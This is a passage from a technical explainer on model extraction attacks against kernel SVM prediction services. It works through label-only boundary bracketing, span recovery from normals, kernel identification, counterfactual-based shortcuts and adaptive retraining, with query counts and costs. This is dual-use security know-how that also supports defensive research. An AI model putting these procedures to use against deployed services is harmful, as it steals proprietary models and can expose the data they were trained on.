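| (-1, 0) | c₁ - c₄ + c₆ = 0 |
| (0, 1) | c₂ + c₅ + c₆ = 0 |
| (0, -1) | c₂ - c₅ + c₆ = 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36c₁ + 0.64c₂ + 0.48c₃ + 0.6c₄ + 0.8c₅ + c₆ = 0 |

The first two equations give c₄ = 0 and c₁ = -c₆, and the next two give c₅ = 0 and c₂ = -c₆. Substituting these into the last equation leaves 0.48c₃ = 0, so c₃ = 0. The score is therefore a constant factor times u² + v² - 1. The origin has label -1, so the constant factor is positive, and the copy u² + v² - 1 gives the victim's label on every input.

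The attack takes about 115 queries, at about 23 per point, compared with six when the service returned scores. The 115 queries would cost about six cents at Google's 2016 price. The exact count for these five segments is 112, including one query for each of the six end points. It is lower than the estimate because the segments are shorter than 4 and need only 21 or 22 halvings each.

An attacker who only wants a good copy needs fewer queries. With ε = 0.01, each point takes about ten queries, and the copy still agrees with the victim on about 99% of the square even with the worst possible combination of bracketing errors.

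A sixth boundary point tests the guess that the kernel is quadratic. *Geometry-Driven Conditioning of Multivariate Vandermonde Matrices in High-Degree Regimes* (Friedland and Yomdin, 2026) explains that a system with as many points as coefficients has a non-zero solution exactly when all the points lie on the zero set of a polynomial of the chosen degree. If the victim's boundary is not a conic, six well-spread points on it will usually leave only the all-zero solution.

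The same procedure works for the cubic kernel. In two dimensions this kernel has ten coefficients, so the procedure needs nine boundary points, which take about 207 queries to find. The number of coefficients rises steeply with the number of input coordinates, which is why Ali and colleagues look for the span of the support vectors first.

### When the boundary points are too alike

In practice, bracketing locates each boundary point with an error of up to ε/2, and the positions of the points determine how much these errors affect the coefficients. With the five points above and ε = 10⁻⁶, each coefficient is off by at most about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

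Now suppose all five points lie on the circle at equally spaced angles within 6° of (1, 0). If the errors alternate in sign, the fitted curve crosses the horizontal axis on the left near -0.4 or -2.5, instead of at -1. The copy is almost perfect near the queried points but badly wrong on the other side of the circle. This happens because (1 - u)² is at most about 0.00003 on the short arc but equals 4 at (-1, 0), so adding a fair amount of this term to the score hardly changes the equations but greatly changes the score on the far side.

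More precise bracketing would help, but spreading the points around the boundary works better and takes fewer queries. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the left-hand crossing would be within about 0.0001 of the right place, but each point would need 13 more queries. The service can also limit precision. If it accepts only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, bracketing along one pixel has to stop after about eight queries, with the boundary still between two neighbouring values.

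Another safeguard is to collect more boundary points than necessary and find the coefficients that fit them best. The attacker puts the features of each point in one row of a matrix and looks for a coefficient vector of length one whose product with the matrix is as close to zero as possible. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* (2018), which studies how to find polynomial equations from points on a curve or surface, compares three ways of doing this. One of these, the singular value decomposition, is accurate and fast. It gives a set of perpendicular directions in coefficient space, each with a singular value that is larger when the points fit those coefficients less well. The attacker takes the direction with the smallest value.

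If two or more singular values are close to zero, several different curves fit the points, and the attacker needs more points from elsewhere on the boundary. A common threshold for "close to zero" allows only for the computer's rounding errors, around 10⁻¹⁶ in relative terms, which is too low here because bracketing errors are far larger. For noisy data, *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* recommends putting the threshold in a large gap between successive singular values.

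The choice of features can cause two problems. The columns for u² and u³ are similar when inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the cubic columns are far larger than the constant one when inputs are in the hundreds. Rescaling the inputs helps with the difference in size. To make the columns less similar, the attacker can replace the powers of u and v with orthogonal polynomials. These span the same space, so they allow the same boundaries, but their columns are nearly perpendicular when there are many well-spread points.

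### Boundaries in several pieces

Bracketing finds one crossing but does not reveal whether there are others. The segment from (-2, 0) to (2, 0) crosses the circle twice, but both ends have label +1, so an attacker who queried only the ends would not detect either crossing.

Whether missing a piece of the boundary matters depends on the polynomial. If the victim's score is uv - 1, the boundary is a hyperbola, and five exact points on one branch determine both branches. If the score is u² - 1, the boundary consists of the lines u = 1 and u = -1. When all five points lie on u = 1, (u - 1) times any linear function fits them. One such copy, (u - 1)(v + 5), gives the wrong label wherever u is below -1, which is a quarter of the square. To recover both lines, the attacker needs at least two of the five points on u = -1.

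Extra boundary points don't always determine the polynomial. Suppose a victim with a cubic kernel has the score (u - 1)(u² + v² + 1). The second factor is always positive, so the boundary is the line u = 1, and (u - 1) times any quadratic is zero at every boundary point the attacker could find. Many of these cubics would add false boundaries to the copy. The attacker can avoid this by trying lower degrees first, since u - 1 alone gives the correct label everywhere.

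Attacks on neural networks now use boundary points in a similar way. A ReLU network consists of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so its score is linear in any region where no unit switches on or off. The attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) collects boundary points, guesses which units are active at each, and solves linear equations for the weights. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) also starts by exploring the boundary, but looks for places where the boundary meets the surfaces on which units switch.

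Unreachable parts of the boundary are a more serious obstacle to extracting neural networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that some units never switch on the part of the boundary that the attack can reach. An attacker cannot recover such a network exactly, even with an exponential number of queries, whereas one branch of the hyperbola was enough to determine the other.

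## Finding the kernel type and the span of the support vectors

For a cubic victim with 100 input coordinates, solving for all 176,851 coefficients from labels would take about four million queries. In 2014, Ali and colleagues found a method that takes fewer queries when the victim has fewer support vectors than input coordinates. The attacker first uses labels to find the span of the support vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums, and then solves for the score only inside that span.

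The circle victim shows why this is enough if we add a third coordinate w and set it to 0 in all five support vectors. The score is still u² + v² - 1 for every w, so the boundary is a cylinder along the w axis. The span is the plane w = 0, and a copy that is correct on this plane is correct everywhere. The attacker can find the plane from the cylinder's surface, because the normal at every point is parallel to the plane.

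### Why normals reveal the span

The normal at a boundary point is the direction perpendicular to the boundary there. It is also the direction of the score's gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes along each coordinate, because the score stays at zero along the boundary. With a polynomial kernel of degree D, the gradient is

∇f(x) = Dα₁(x·x₁ + 1)ᴰ⁻¹ x₁ + … + Dαₘ(x·xₘ + 1)ᴰ⁻¹ xₘ

This is a weighted sum of the support vectors, so every normal lies in their span. The same holds for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) kernel, where the coefficient of xᵢ is αᵢa(1 - tanh²(a x·xᵢ + c)). These coefficients change from point to point, so the normals at different points usually point in different directions, and enough of them together span the same space as the support vectors.

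With the linear kernel, D = 1 and the numbers no longer depend on x, so all normals are the same vector. They reveal one direction, however many support vectors there are. The attacker needs only that direction and one boundary point to determine the whole linear model.

With the RBF kernel, the gradient also contains the input itself:

∇f(x) = -2γ[α₁K(x, x₁)(x - x₁) + … + αₘK(x, xₘ)(x - xₘ)]

On the boundary the score is zero, so the kernel terms αᵢK(x, xᵢ) add up to -b. Collecting the multiples of x gives

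∇f(x) = 2γb x + 2γ[α₁K(x, x₁)x₁ + … + αₘK(x, xₘ)xₘ]

The second part lies in the span of the support vectors, but the first adds a multiple of the boundary point x to the normal at x. If the attacker could measure the gradient's length as well as its direction, that multiple would be 2γb at every boundary point. The attacker can learn only the direction from labels and so works with unit normals, for which the multiple is 2γb/‖∇f(x)‖ and varies along the boundary.

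### Measuring a normal from labels

The attacker finds one boundary point x by bracketing. They then choose pairs of inputs with different labels on a tiny sphere around x and bracket between them, which gives more boundary points within distance δ of x. The boundary is almost flat at this scale, so the attacker fits a hyperplane to the points and takes the direction perpendicular to it as the normal. Ali and colleagues got consistently good estimates from about 2d nearby points, with δ = 10⁻³ and a bracketing precision of ε = 10⁻⁶.

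If the patch is too small, bracketing errors tilt the hyperplane noticeably. The tilt is roughly ε/(2δ), which is 0.03° here. If the patch is too large, the boundary bends within it. On the unit circle, a boundary point 10⁻³ away from x lies about 5 × 10⁻⁷ off the tangent line, which is about the same as the worst bracketing error. Ali and colleagues tried values of δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ on a cubic victim, and the largest worked best.

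A service that accepts only whole-number pixel values would interfere with this step. The patch would have to be many pixel steps wide to make the bracketing errors small by comparison, and the boundary may bend a lot over that distance.

The attacker repeats the measurement at many boundary points and puts the normals side by side in a matrix. For a nonlinear polynomial or tanh kernel, the singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the span. If the normals were exact, the number of non-zero singular values would be the dimension of the span, which equals m when the support vectors are linearly independent. When the normals have small errors, the attacker instead looks for a large gap between singular values, as with noisy boundary points.

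### Removing the shifts for an RBF kernel

For an RBF victim, the attacker has to find how much of each boundary point to subtract from its normal. With the right amounts, all the corrected normals lie in the span and the matrix has rank m. Ali and colleagues therefore look for the amounts that make the rank as low as possible.

Minimising the rank directly is NP-hard, so the attack minimises the nuclear norm instead, which is the sum of the singular values. This problem is convex, so standard software can solve it, but the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm may not have the lowest rank. When estimating the resources the attack needs, Ali and colleagues assumed without proof that the two problems have the same solution.

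A victim with a single support vector shows both outcomes. Suppose the support vector is at (1, 0, 0), with weight -1 and b = exp(-γ), so the boundary is a sphere of radius 1 around it. The attacker measures the normals at the six points where lines through the centre parallel to the axes meet the sphere. These normals are (±1, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1), which span all three dimensions. Subtracting each boundary point from its own normal always leaves (-1, 0, 0), so the corrected normals all lie on the line through the support vector. The nuclear norm falls from 4.24 to 2.45, and its minimum, 2.24, gives the same line.

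If the support vector is instead at (2, 0, 0), the corrected normals become (-2, 0, 0) and their nuclear norm rises to 4.90, while that of the uncorrected normals stays at 4.24. The minimum is now 2.83, and it gives the plane perpendicular to the support vector instead of the line through it. The attacker can avoid this error by subtracting a constant vector from all inputs to bring the origin nearer the support vectors. An RBF kernel depends only on distances, so the shift doesn't change the victim's labels.

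### Identifying the kernel from slices

To find out which kernel the victim uses, Ali and colleagues look at where the boundary crosses a two-dimensional plane through a pair of inputs close to the boundary, for instance the plane that also contains the origin. Every input x on the plane can be written as p + sU₁ + tU₂, where p is one of the two inputs, U₁ and U₂ are fixed directions, and s and t are numbers. Each x·xᵢ is then linear in s and t, so a kernel of degree D gives a polynomial of degree D in s and t. The boundary therefore crosses the plane in a line, a conic or a cubic curve when D is 1, 2 or 3, however many coordinates the inputs have.

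The attacker brackets at least nine points on this curve, fits a quadratic and then a cubic polynomial, and votes for the lowest degree with a small enough error. Some cubic curve passes through any nine points, so the attacker needs at least a tenth to test the cubic. If neither polynomial fits, the kernel is probably RBF or tanh. The attacker can use the normals to distinguish these two, because tanh normals lie in the span without any correction.

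A single plane can be misleading, so Ali and colleagues repeated the test at 25 places and took a majority vote. For randomly generated victims, they report a specificity close to 100% for polynomial kernels but only about 80% for RBF and tanh kernels, and they attribute the errors to the voting scheme. Some errors would be hard to avoid under any scheme. An RBF victim with one support vector has a sphere as its boundary, and every slice through a sphere is a circle, which a quadratic kernel can also produce. The boundary from a very wide RBF kernel can also look quadratic. Such a mistake would matter little to an attacker who only wants predictions, because the quadratic copy fits the boundary almost as well.

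The test also assumes that the attacker can see the inputs the SVM receives. Many image classifiers first convert the image into a list of features, such as the directions of its edges. To find the right features, Ali and Ho, in *Deconstructing Binary Classifiers in Computer Vision*, convert the boundary images into each of several candidate kinds and check whether the points form a boundary of a recognisable type. The wrong features usually distort the boundary so much that no kernel fits.

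In a test on the pedestrian detector in OpenCV, a widely used vision library, the attack searched more than 100 candidate features and found the right ones. The recovered weight vector was within 2° of the true one, and the whole process took no more than an hour. This detector is a linear SVM, so the result is stronger evidence that the attack can find the preprocessing than that it can handle nonlinear kernels.

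### Recovering a polynomial victim

Once the attacker knows the span, they can describe each input by its m coordinates inside the span and ignore the rest. For a cubic victim with 100 input coordinates and 12 support vectors, this reduces the number of coefficients from 176,851 to 455. The attacker brackets boundary points inside the span and solves for the coefficients as before, which takes about 10,000 more queries. For a kernel of degree D, the number of boundary points needed grows in proportion to mᴰ.

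Ali and colleagues then turn the coefficients into quasi-support vectors, substitute points that give the same score as the real ones, by writing the polynomial as a sum of Dth powers of linear functions. For a quadratic kernel, the attacker puts the coefficients in a symmetric matrix and computes its eigenvectors, each of which gives one square. The circle victim's score becomes u² + v² - 1², so the copy can compute it with three squares instead of five kernel terms. Cubic kernels need a tensor decomposition, a harder version of the same calculation for a three-way array.

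### How well the attack worked

In their main experiments, Ali and colleagues attacked randomly generated victims with 30 input coordinates and 12 support vectors. Each attack took 60,000 to 70,000 queries and at most a few minutes on an ordinary computer. That many queries would cost about $33 at Google's 2016 price.

Most of these queries go to measuring the normals. The attacker measured 100 normals from 60 nearby boundary points each, or 6,000 points in total. The two ends of each bracketing segment lay on a sphere of radius 10⁻³, so they were at most 2 × 10⁻³ apart. Reducing this to 10⁻⁶ takes about 11 halvings, at one query each, so the 6,000 points need about 66,000 queries. This is a rough check because it leaves out the queries for the slices, the end points of the segments and the first boundary point of each patch.

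For 100 victims of each polynomial type, Ali and colleagues compared the recovered span with the true one. They give the accuracy as a cosine of 0.99, or an angle of about 8°. That is much larger than the 0.03° error they expected in a single normal, probably because some support vectors contribute little to any normal. For RBF victims, they recovered the correct span only when they corrected for shifts.

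They also attacked two SVMs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The first had a cubic kernel and separated the digit 2 from 0, 5, 7 and 8. The votes from 200 slices clearly favoured a cubic kernel, and the gap in the singular values correctly indicated 275 support vectors. Ali and colleagues did not go on to recover this victim's score. Finding the span takes about 4.8 million queries even with as few normals as possible, because MNIST images have 784 pixels. Recovering the score would then take another 81 million queries, because a cubic in 275 coordinates has about 3.5 million coefficients. The full attack would cost about $43,000 at Google's 2016 price, and the matrix of equations would fill about 100 terabytes.

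The second SVM had a quadratic kernel and recognised the digit 1. Ali and colleagues reduced the images to 60 coordinates before training, and the victim had 48 support vectors. This time they completed the attack and tested the copy:

| | Victim | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Images of 1 classified correctly | 97.30% | 100.00% |
| Other images classified correctly | 99.17% | 96.27% |

Ali and colleagues say the copy performed slightly better than the original, but it made more than four times as many mistakes on digits other than 1. For a stolen model, how often its labels differ from the original's matters more than its accuracy. The two models labeled 2.7% of the images of 1 differently and at least 2.9% of the others, so they matched on about 97% of images at best. Recovery is exact in theory, so errors in the normals or the fitted coefficients must have affected the copy.

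The copy was good enough that Ali and colleagues could retrain it with new examples to recognise the digit 8 as well. The victim model had recognised none of the images of 8, while the retrained model recognised 92.31% of them and still classified 97.93% of the other digits correctly.

For this victim, the attacker would have done better to skip finding the span. Measuring the 800 normals that Ali and colleagues used would take about a million queries by the same arithmetic, while fitting all 1,891 coefficients directly would take about 43,000 queries. Even with the minimum number of normals, finding the span of a quadratic victim saves queries only if m is below about 0.4d. For cubic victims the saving is much larger, because the number of coefficients grows with the cube of the number of coordinates.

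### Too many support vectors, or dependent ones

If there are at least as many support vectors as coordinates, their span is usually the whole input space. The original circle victim has five support vectors in two dimensions. Its normals point in every direction in the plane, so there is no gap in the singular values and the attacker can't drop any direction. The attacker learns from these queries only that they must fit all the coefficients. The same can easily happen with a table of 20 columns and thousands of training examples.

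Linearly dependent support vectors cause a different error. The cylinder victim has five support vectors in three dimensions, but they lie in one plane, so the singular values give a dimension of two. Ali and Ho state that the dimension equals the number of support vectors only if the vectors are independent and there are fewer of them than coordinates. An attacker who wants a copy doesn't need to know how many support vectors there are, since the span is enough. But someone using the attack to estimate how many training examples the victim stores would get two instead of five.

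Two nearly identical support vectors are a problem in practice even when they are linearly independent, because the direction between them affects the normals so little that its singular value can be indistinguishable from the errors.

### RBF and tanh victims after the span

For an RBF or tanh victim, knowing the span reduces each support vector from d unknown coordinates to m, but those m coordinates are still inside exponentials or tanh functions. In 2014, Ali and colleagues left this problem to future research.

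Researchers have since made progress on models that return exact scores. The score of a tanh kernel SVM has the same form as the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of m tanh units, where unit i has input weights axᵢ and constant c. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, prove that the exact outputs at almost any choice of 2P + 1 inputs determine such a network with P parameters, up to reordering the units and flipping their signs. They exclude networks with redundant units, such as two units with the same input weights and constant.

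For a tanh victim with d = 30 and m = 12, P is 385, so 771 scores would be enough. Grohs and Trödler also prove that gradient descent finds the parameters if it starts close enough to them, but they do not show how to find such a starting point.

*Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* (Fornasier, Klock and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that does not need a good first guess. It uses second derivatives, estimated from the differences between scores at nearby inputs. For a tanh kernel, the matrix of second derivatives is a weighted sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, which reveals more than the normals do. Infinitely many directions lie in the span of x₁ and x₂, but if the two are independent, the only rank-one matrices in the span of x₁x₁ᵀ and x₂x₂ᵀ are multiples of those two. The attacker can therefore look for individual support vectors. The method worked in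 experiments with up to about d²/2 units, but its proof assumes that the units' input weights are random vectors of length one and that all units count equally in the output, whereas an SVM's support vectors have different lengths and weights.

For RBF kernels, Prony's method, from 1795, solves the one-dimensional case. Suppose the score is a sum of m bumps at positions tᵢ, with γ known and b = 0. Multiplying the score at t by exp(γt²) turns each bump into a constant times exp(2γtᵢt), which is a geometric sequence when the values of t are equally spaced. From 2m values, Prony's method finds the m ratios, which give the positions tᵢ, by solving linear equations and then finding the zeros of a polynomial. *Modifications of Prony's Method for the Recovery and Sparse Approximation* (2020) recovers ten Gaussian bumps from 20 samples this way.

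In principle, this also applies to an RBF SVM with many coordinates, because its score along any straight line is a sum of such bumps plus b. A query far from every support vector returns b, which the attacker can subtract. They would then need to match the positions on different lines that belong to the same support vector. Rounding would be a serious problem, since with γ = 1 the factor exp(γt²) multiplies an error at t = 5 by 70 billion.

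None of these methods works from labels alone. The label-only attacks on ReLU networks depend on bends in the boundary, which occur exactly where a unit switches on or off (*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, 2026). The boundary of an RBF or tanh SVM is smooth, so it has no such bends. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) gave the same reason why its attack could not handle smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

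*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez et al., 2026) describes an attack that recovers networks with smooth units, including sigmoids, if the units become nearly linear outside a narrow region. Tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, so the attack may extend to tanh kernels, but it uses higher-order derivatives, which are much harder to get from labels than from scores. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei et al., 2026) describes label-only attacks on several kinds of unit, including HardTanh, a three-piece linear approximation of tanh, but not on tanh itself or Gaussian units. No published attack appears to recover an RBF or tanh kernel SVM exactly from its labels.

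An attacker might still locate some RBF support vectors if the kernel is narrow. Where one bump is far from all the others, the boundary around it is almost a sphere centred on the support vector, which is a training example. The attacker can find this centre by extending two normals to the boundary until they meet. With 30 coordinates, estimating two normals takes about 1,400 queries. The method follows from the geometry, but Ali and colleagues did not try it, and the attacker would first have to find the bump.

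### Normals from explanations

If a service returns the nearest counterfactual (the closest input with the other label, by Euclidean distance), the attacker doesn't have to measure normals. The counterfactual z of an input x lies practically on the boundary, and the line from x to z must be perpendicular to the boundary, because otherwise moving z along the boundary could bring it closer to x. One query therefore gives both a boundary point and its normal. With labels alone and 30 coordinates, getting the same information takes about 680 queries.

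For a linear victim, that is the whole model. Otto and colleagues prove that a single counterfactual is enough if the distance measure is smooth, as Euclidean distance is. For a quadratic kernel, the circle victim needs three:

| Query | Counterfactual | From the boundary point | From the normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | c₁ + c₄ + c₆ = 0 | c₃ + c₅ = 0 |
| (-2, 0) | (-1, 0) | c₁ - c₄ + c₆ = 0 | -c₃ + c₅ = 0 |
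| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | c₂ + c₅ + c₆ = 0 | c₃ + c₄ = 0 |

For instance, the normal at (1, 0) is horizontal, so the score's derivative in the v direction is zero there, which gives c₃ + c₅ = 0. Together, the six equations give c₃ = c₄ = c₅ = 0 and c₁ = c₂ = -c₆, which is the circle again. Bracketing took about 115 queries to reach the same result.

More generally, m + 1 counterfactuals in general position are enough to recover a quadratic victim with m independent support vectors. Their normals give the span of the support vectors, and each boundary point with its normal gives, up to a factor, the product of the symmetric coefficient matrix and one vector. The matrix has m + 1 rows, so the products for m + 1 independent vectors determine it up to scale. With 30 coordinates and 12 support vectors, 13 queries would replace the tens of thousands that Ali and colleagues used.

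These savings for kernel SVMs are inferred from the geometry, and no experiment seems to have tested them. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 13 studies of model extraction with explanations up to August 2026, and none of the targets it lists is a kernel SVM.

The saving also depends on how the service computes its counterfactuals. If it measures distance by the sum of the changes in all coordinates, the nearest counterfactual often changes only one coordinate. This counterfactual is still on the boundary, but it no longer reveals the normal. Otto and colleagues find that with such a measure, extracting even a linear model takes d + 1 counterfactuals instead of one. A service that returns a real person's record as the counterfactual reveals neither a boundary point nor a normal. The line from x to the counterfactual is still perpendicular to the boundary if the search stops at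 a point that is closer to x than its neighbours on the boundary, even if it isn't the closest point overall.

It is unclear how often attackers will find a suitable service. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that one attack on decision trees needs the nearest counterfactual within a box the attacker chooses, which deployed services rarely offer. The attack on a kernel SVM wouldn't need the box, but it would need counterfactuals that lie exactly on the boundary.

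A gradient explanation would help even more, because the attacker could ask for the gradient at any input. For polynomial and tanh kernels, the gradient lies in the span of the support vectors everywhere, so the attacker would not need boundary points to find the span. For the circle victim, the gradients at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which determine the score up to a constant. One boundary point then gives the constant. Oksuz and colleagues report an experiment on a convolutional network for MNIST digits in which 10 gradient queries gave the same 95% accuracy as 1,000 label queries.

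Weaker explanations, such as LIME and SHAP estimates of how much each feature contributed to an answer, may not help at all. Magara and colleagues found that, across six tabular datasets and five kinds of model, changing the features these methods rank highest gave an attacker no systematic advantage over changing features at random. A ranking shows which coordinates matter most near an input, but not the exact proportions between the components of a normal vector.

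For an RBF victim, 100 nearest counterfactuals could replace the 60,000 to 70,000 queries it takes to find the span, but the attacker would still have no finite set of coefficients to solve for. The attacker could instead use the counterfactuals to label training data for a copy. If the nearest counterfactual of (2, 0) is (1, 0), every input less than 1 away from (2, 0) must have the same label as (2, 0), so the attacker can label any number of points in that disc without further queries.

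## Retraining a copy of an RBF kernel SVM

An attacker can use labels to find boundary points of an RBF victim as easily as for any other kernel, but cannot solve for the score from them. The feature list φ(x) is infinitely long, so infinitely many scores are zero at all the boundary points, however many the attacker collects.

Truncating the RBF kernel's feature map φ doesn't help the attacker much. Expanding the kernel in powers of x·y gives polynomial terms, and keeping only those up to degree five still leaves 324,632 features when the input has 30 coordinates. Tramèr and colleagues tried approximations of φ and found that retraining worked better.

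Retraining avoids the problem by fitting an ordinary SVM to inputs that the victim has labelled. The SVM is trained to find the score that separates the two labels with the widest margin in feature space. With any kernel, this score is a weighted sum of kernel terms centred on the training inputs. Here those inputs are the attacker's queries, so training has to determine only one weight per query, plus b, instead of infinitely many unknowns. For the same reason, the retrained copy contains none of the victim's training data, unlike the copies that Barzilai and colleagues fitted to scores.

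The attacker has to find γ but not the other main setting of an SVM, the penalty C for misclassified training examples. Owners tune C because real data contain errors and overlapping classes. If the victim always gives the same label to the same input, its labels have no such noise. An RBF SVM can fit any labels on distinct inputs, so the attacker can set C very high.

### Three ways to choose the queries

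In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways of spending a fixed number of queries:

- **Uniform:** draw all the inputs at random from the permitted range.
- **Line search:** bracket the victim's boundary and train on all the inputs queried along the way.
- **Adaptive:** spend part of the budget on uniform inputs and train a first copy. Then, in several rounds, query inputs near the copy's own boundary and retrain.

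They tested these strategies on RBF SVMs trained on six two-class datasets. Two were synthetic and had two coordinates each. The other four had 8 to 112 coordinates and described tumours, diabetes patients, mushrooms and people's incomes. The adaptive strategy worked best. With the largest budgets, which averaged 2,050 queries, the copies reached over 99% agreement with the originals. That many queries cost about $1.03 at Google's 2016 price.

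The budgets were multiples of d + 1, where d is the number of input coordinates. The average of 2,050 queries corresponds to a multiple of 50, which is 150 queries for each synthetic dataset and 5,650 for the mushroom dataset. For linear victims, adaptive retraining reached 99% with 827 queries on average, so the curved boundaries required about 2.5 times as many.

Line search probably does worse because bracketing produces pairs of almost identical inputs with opposite labels. SVM training penalizes any score below +1 for one input of each pair and any score above -1 for the other. If the two are 0.001 apart, the score has to rise by 2 over that distance to avoid both penalties, which takes very large weights. The queries also cluster on a few segments. At ten queries per boundary point, a budget of 2,050 finds only 205 points.

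None of the six datasets contains images or other inputs with thousands of coordinates. An image drawn uniformly at random looks like static, and a victim may well give all such images the same label. Schmidl describes attacks on neural networks for digits and traffic signs that needed some natural images to start with for the copy to agree well with the victim on test data.

### Finding γ

Tramèr and colleagues found γ by extract-and-test, comparing copies trained with different candidate values. If γ is too large, the copy is accurate near its queries but returns the sign of b everywhere else, while a value that is too small makes the boundary too smooth.

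An attacker can easily reuse the same answers for every candidate γ when the queries are uniform. Adaptive queries lie near the boundary of a copy with one particular γ, so they may suit that value better than the others. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn of this bias when labels chosen for one type of model are used to train another. An attacker can avoid most of it by using the initial uniform queries to choose γ before making adaptive ones.

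Testing the candidate copies also takes queries. Measuring an agreement of 99% to within one percentage point takes about 400 held-out inputs, which is a lot if the attack itself needs only a few hundred. An attacker who only wants to know which copy is best can use fewer queries by comparing the copies on millions of inputs offline and sending the victim only those on which they disagree, since an input that every copy labels the same way can't help to choose between them.

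### Querying one input at a time

In 2019, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a version of adaptive retraining that adds one query at a time:

1. Query a few uniformly drawn inputs and train a first copy.
2. Draw k new inputs at random and compute each one's score under the copy.
3. Send the victim only the input whose score is nearest zero.
4. Add the answer to the training data, retrain the copy, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

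Suppose the attacker starts on the circle victim with (0, 0), labelled -1, and (2, 0), labelled +1, and trains an RBF copy with γ = 1/2. The copy has one bump at each point, with equal and opposite weights, so its boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, u = 1. It agrees with the victim on only 45% of the square. The attacker then draws four candidates:

| Candidate | Copy's score |
|---|---|
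| (1.8, 0.3) | 0.86 |
| (0.9, 1.5) | -0.05 |
| (0.2, -0.4) | -0.84 |
| (-1.5, -1) | -0.23 |

The attacker queries (0.9, 1.5), which the victim labels +1 but the copy had labeled -1. After retraining on the three points, the copy's boundary becomes a closed curve around the origin that crosses the horizontal axis at about -1.77 and 0.95. Agreement with the victim rises to 77%, still slightly worse than always answering +1. However, the boundary now has the right general shape, and further queries can move its left side closer to the origin.

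The attacker computes the candidates' scores on the copy, so choosing an input uses no queries and they can draw as many candidates as they like. With 59 candidates, there is a 95% chance that the chosen one is among the 5% of inputs with scores nearest zero. The method does take computing time, because a budget of 1,000 queries means training about 1,000 small SVMs. The attacker also has to wait for each answer before choosing the next input.

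The idea comes from active learning, which tries to train a model with as few labels as possible by choosing which inputs to label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that any active learning method that can generate its own inputs is also a model extraction attack when the victim model supplies the labels instead of a person. A prediction service returns a label even for generated inputs that a person might be unable to label.

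For some models, the savings in queries are provable. If the labels on a line change from -1 to +1 at one unknown place, reducing the error to ε takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε with random queries, but only log(1/ε) with bracketing. Similar results hold for linear classifiers with more coordinates, if the inputs follow a suitable distribution. No such guarantee covers RBF SVMs in general. The standard bounds grow with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models of a given type can label in every possible way, which is infinite for RBF SVMs. Zhao and colleagues likewise concluded in 2025 that existing theory is not enough to determine how many queries extraction requires under different constraints.

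Querying near the copy's boundary can also leave part of the victim's boundary undiscovered. Suppose the victim returns -1 inside two circles of radius 0.5, centred at (-1, 0) and (1, 0), and +1 elsewhere in the square. Each circle fills about 5% of the square, so 20 uniformly random starting queries have a 37% chance of all missing a given circle. If they hit only the left circle, the inputs nearest the copy's boundary all lie around that circle, and the attacker may keep refining the copy there without ever querying the right circle.

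A narrow RBF kernel gives some protection against this. Far from all queries, the copy's score is close to b, so if b is near zero, unexplored regions count as uncertain and the attacker will query them. If b is not near zero, the attacker has to set aside some queries for exploring. In Schmidl's experiments on neural networks, the most efficient of five strategies combined inputs near the copy's boundary with inputs spread out over the data, although it worked only when the victim was itself accurate.

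### How much the new method saves

Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran their method and adaptive retraining on four of the 2016 datasets:

| Dataset | Queries, adaptive retraining | Accuracy | Queries, one at a time | Accuracy | Ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% | 11 |
| Breast Cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% | 9 |
| Adult | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% | 227 |
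| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% | 5 |

They describe this as a 5- to 224-fold improvement with comparable accuracy, though the Adult figures give 227. What they call test accuracy is almost certainly agreement with the victim. Classifiers rarely predict the true labels of the Diabetes data much more than 80% of the time, so 98.5% would be implausible as ordinary accuracy.

On three of the datasets, the copy made with fewer queries agreed with the victim less often than the other copy did, by 4.0 percentage points on Mushroom, 2.9 on Breast Cancer and 3.7 on Diabetes. It therefore disagreed with the victim 3.5 to 5 times as often. The last few points of agreement usually take the most queries, so part of the saving comes from stopping earlier.

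The older attack may also have used more queries than it needed. All four of its query counts equal 100(d + 1) + 1, with d as in the 2016 paper, so they look like budgets fixed in advance. They are twice the largest budgets that Tramèr and colleagues used on RBF SVMs, which were already enough for over 99% agreement on average. If the ratios were calculated from those smaller budgets, they would fall to between about 3 and 6 for Mushroom, Breast Cancer and Diabetes.

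It is also unclear exactly what the older attack was. In the 2016 paper, line search and adaptive retraining are separate strategies, and the adaptive one already selects inputs using the copy. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that the older attack finds uncertain inputs by line search, which uses several queries for each, and they list measuring uncertainty on the copy as an advantage of their own method. They also say that their measure of uncertainty is more informative than the distance from the boundary, but the size of an SVM's score is proportional to that distance in feature space.

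The clearest remaining difference is that the new method retrains after every answer. If an attacker picks 100 inputs at once, many may lie near the same misplaced stretch of the copy's boundary, where one or two answers would have been enough to correct it. Retraining after each answer could well save many queries, but the table doesn't show how many.

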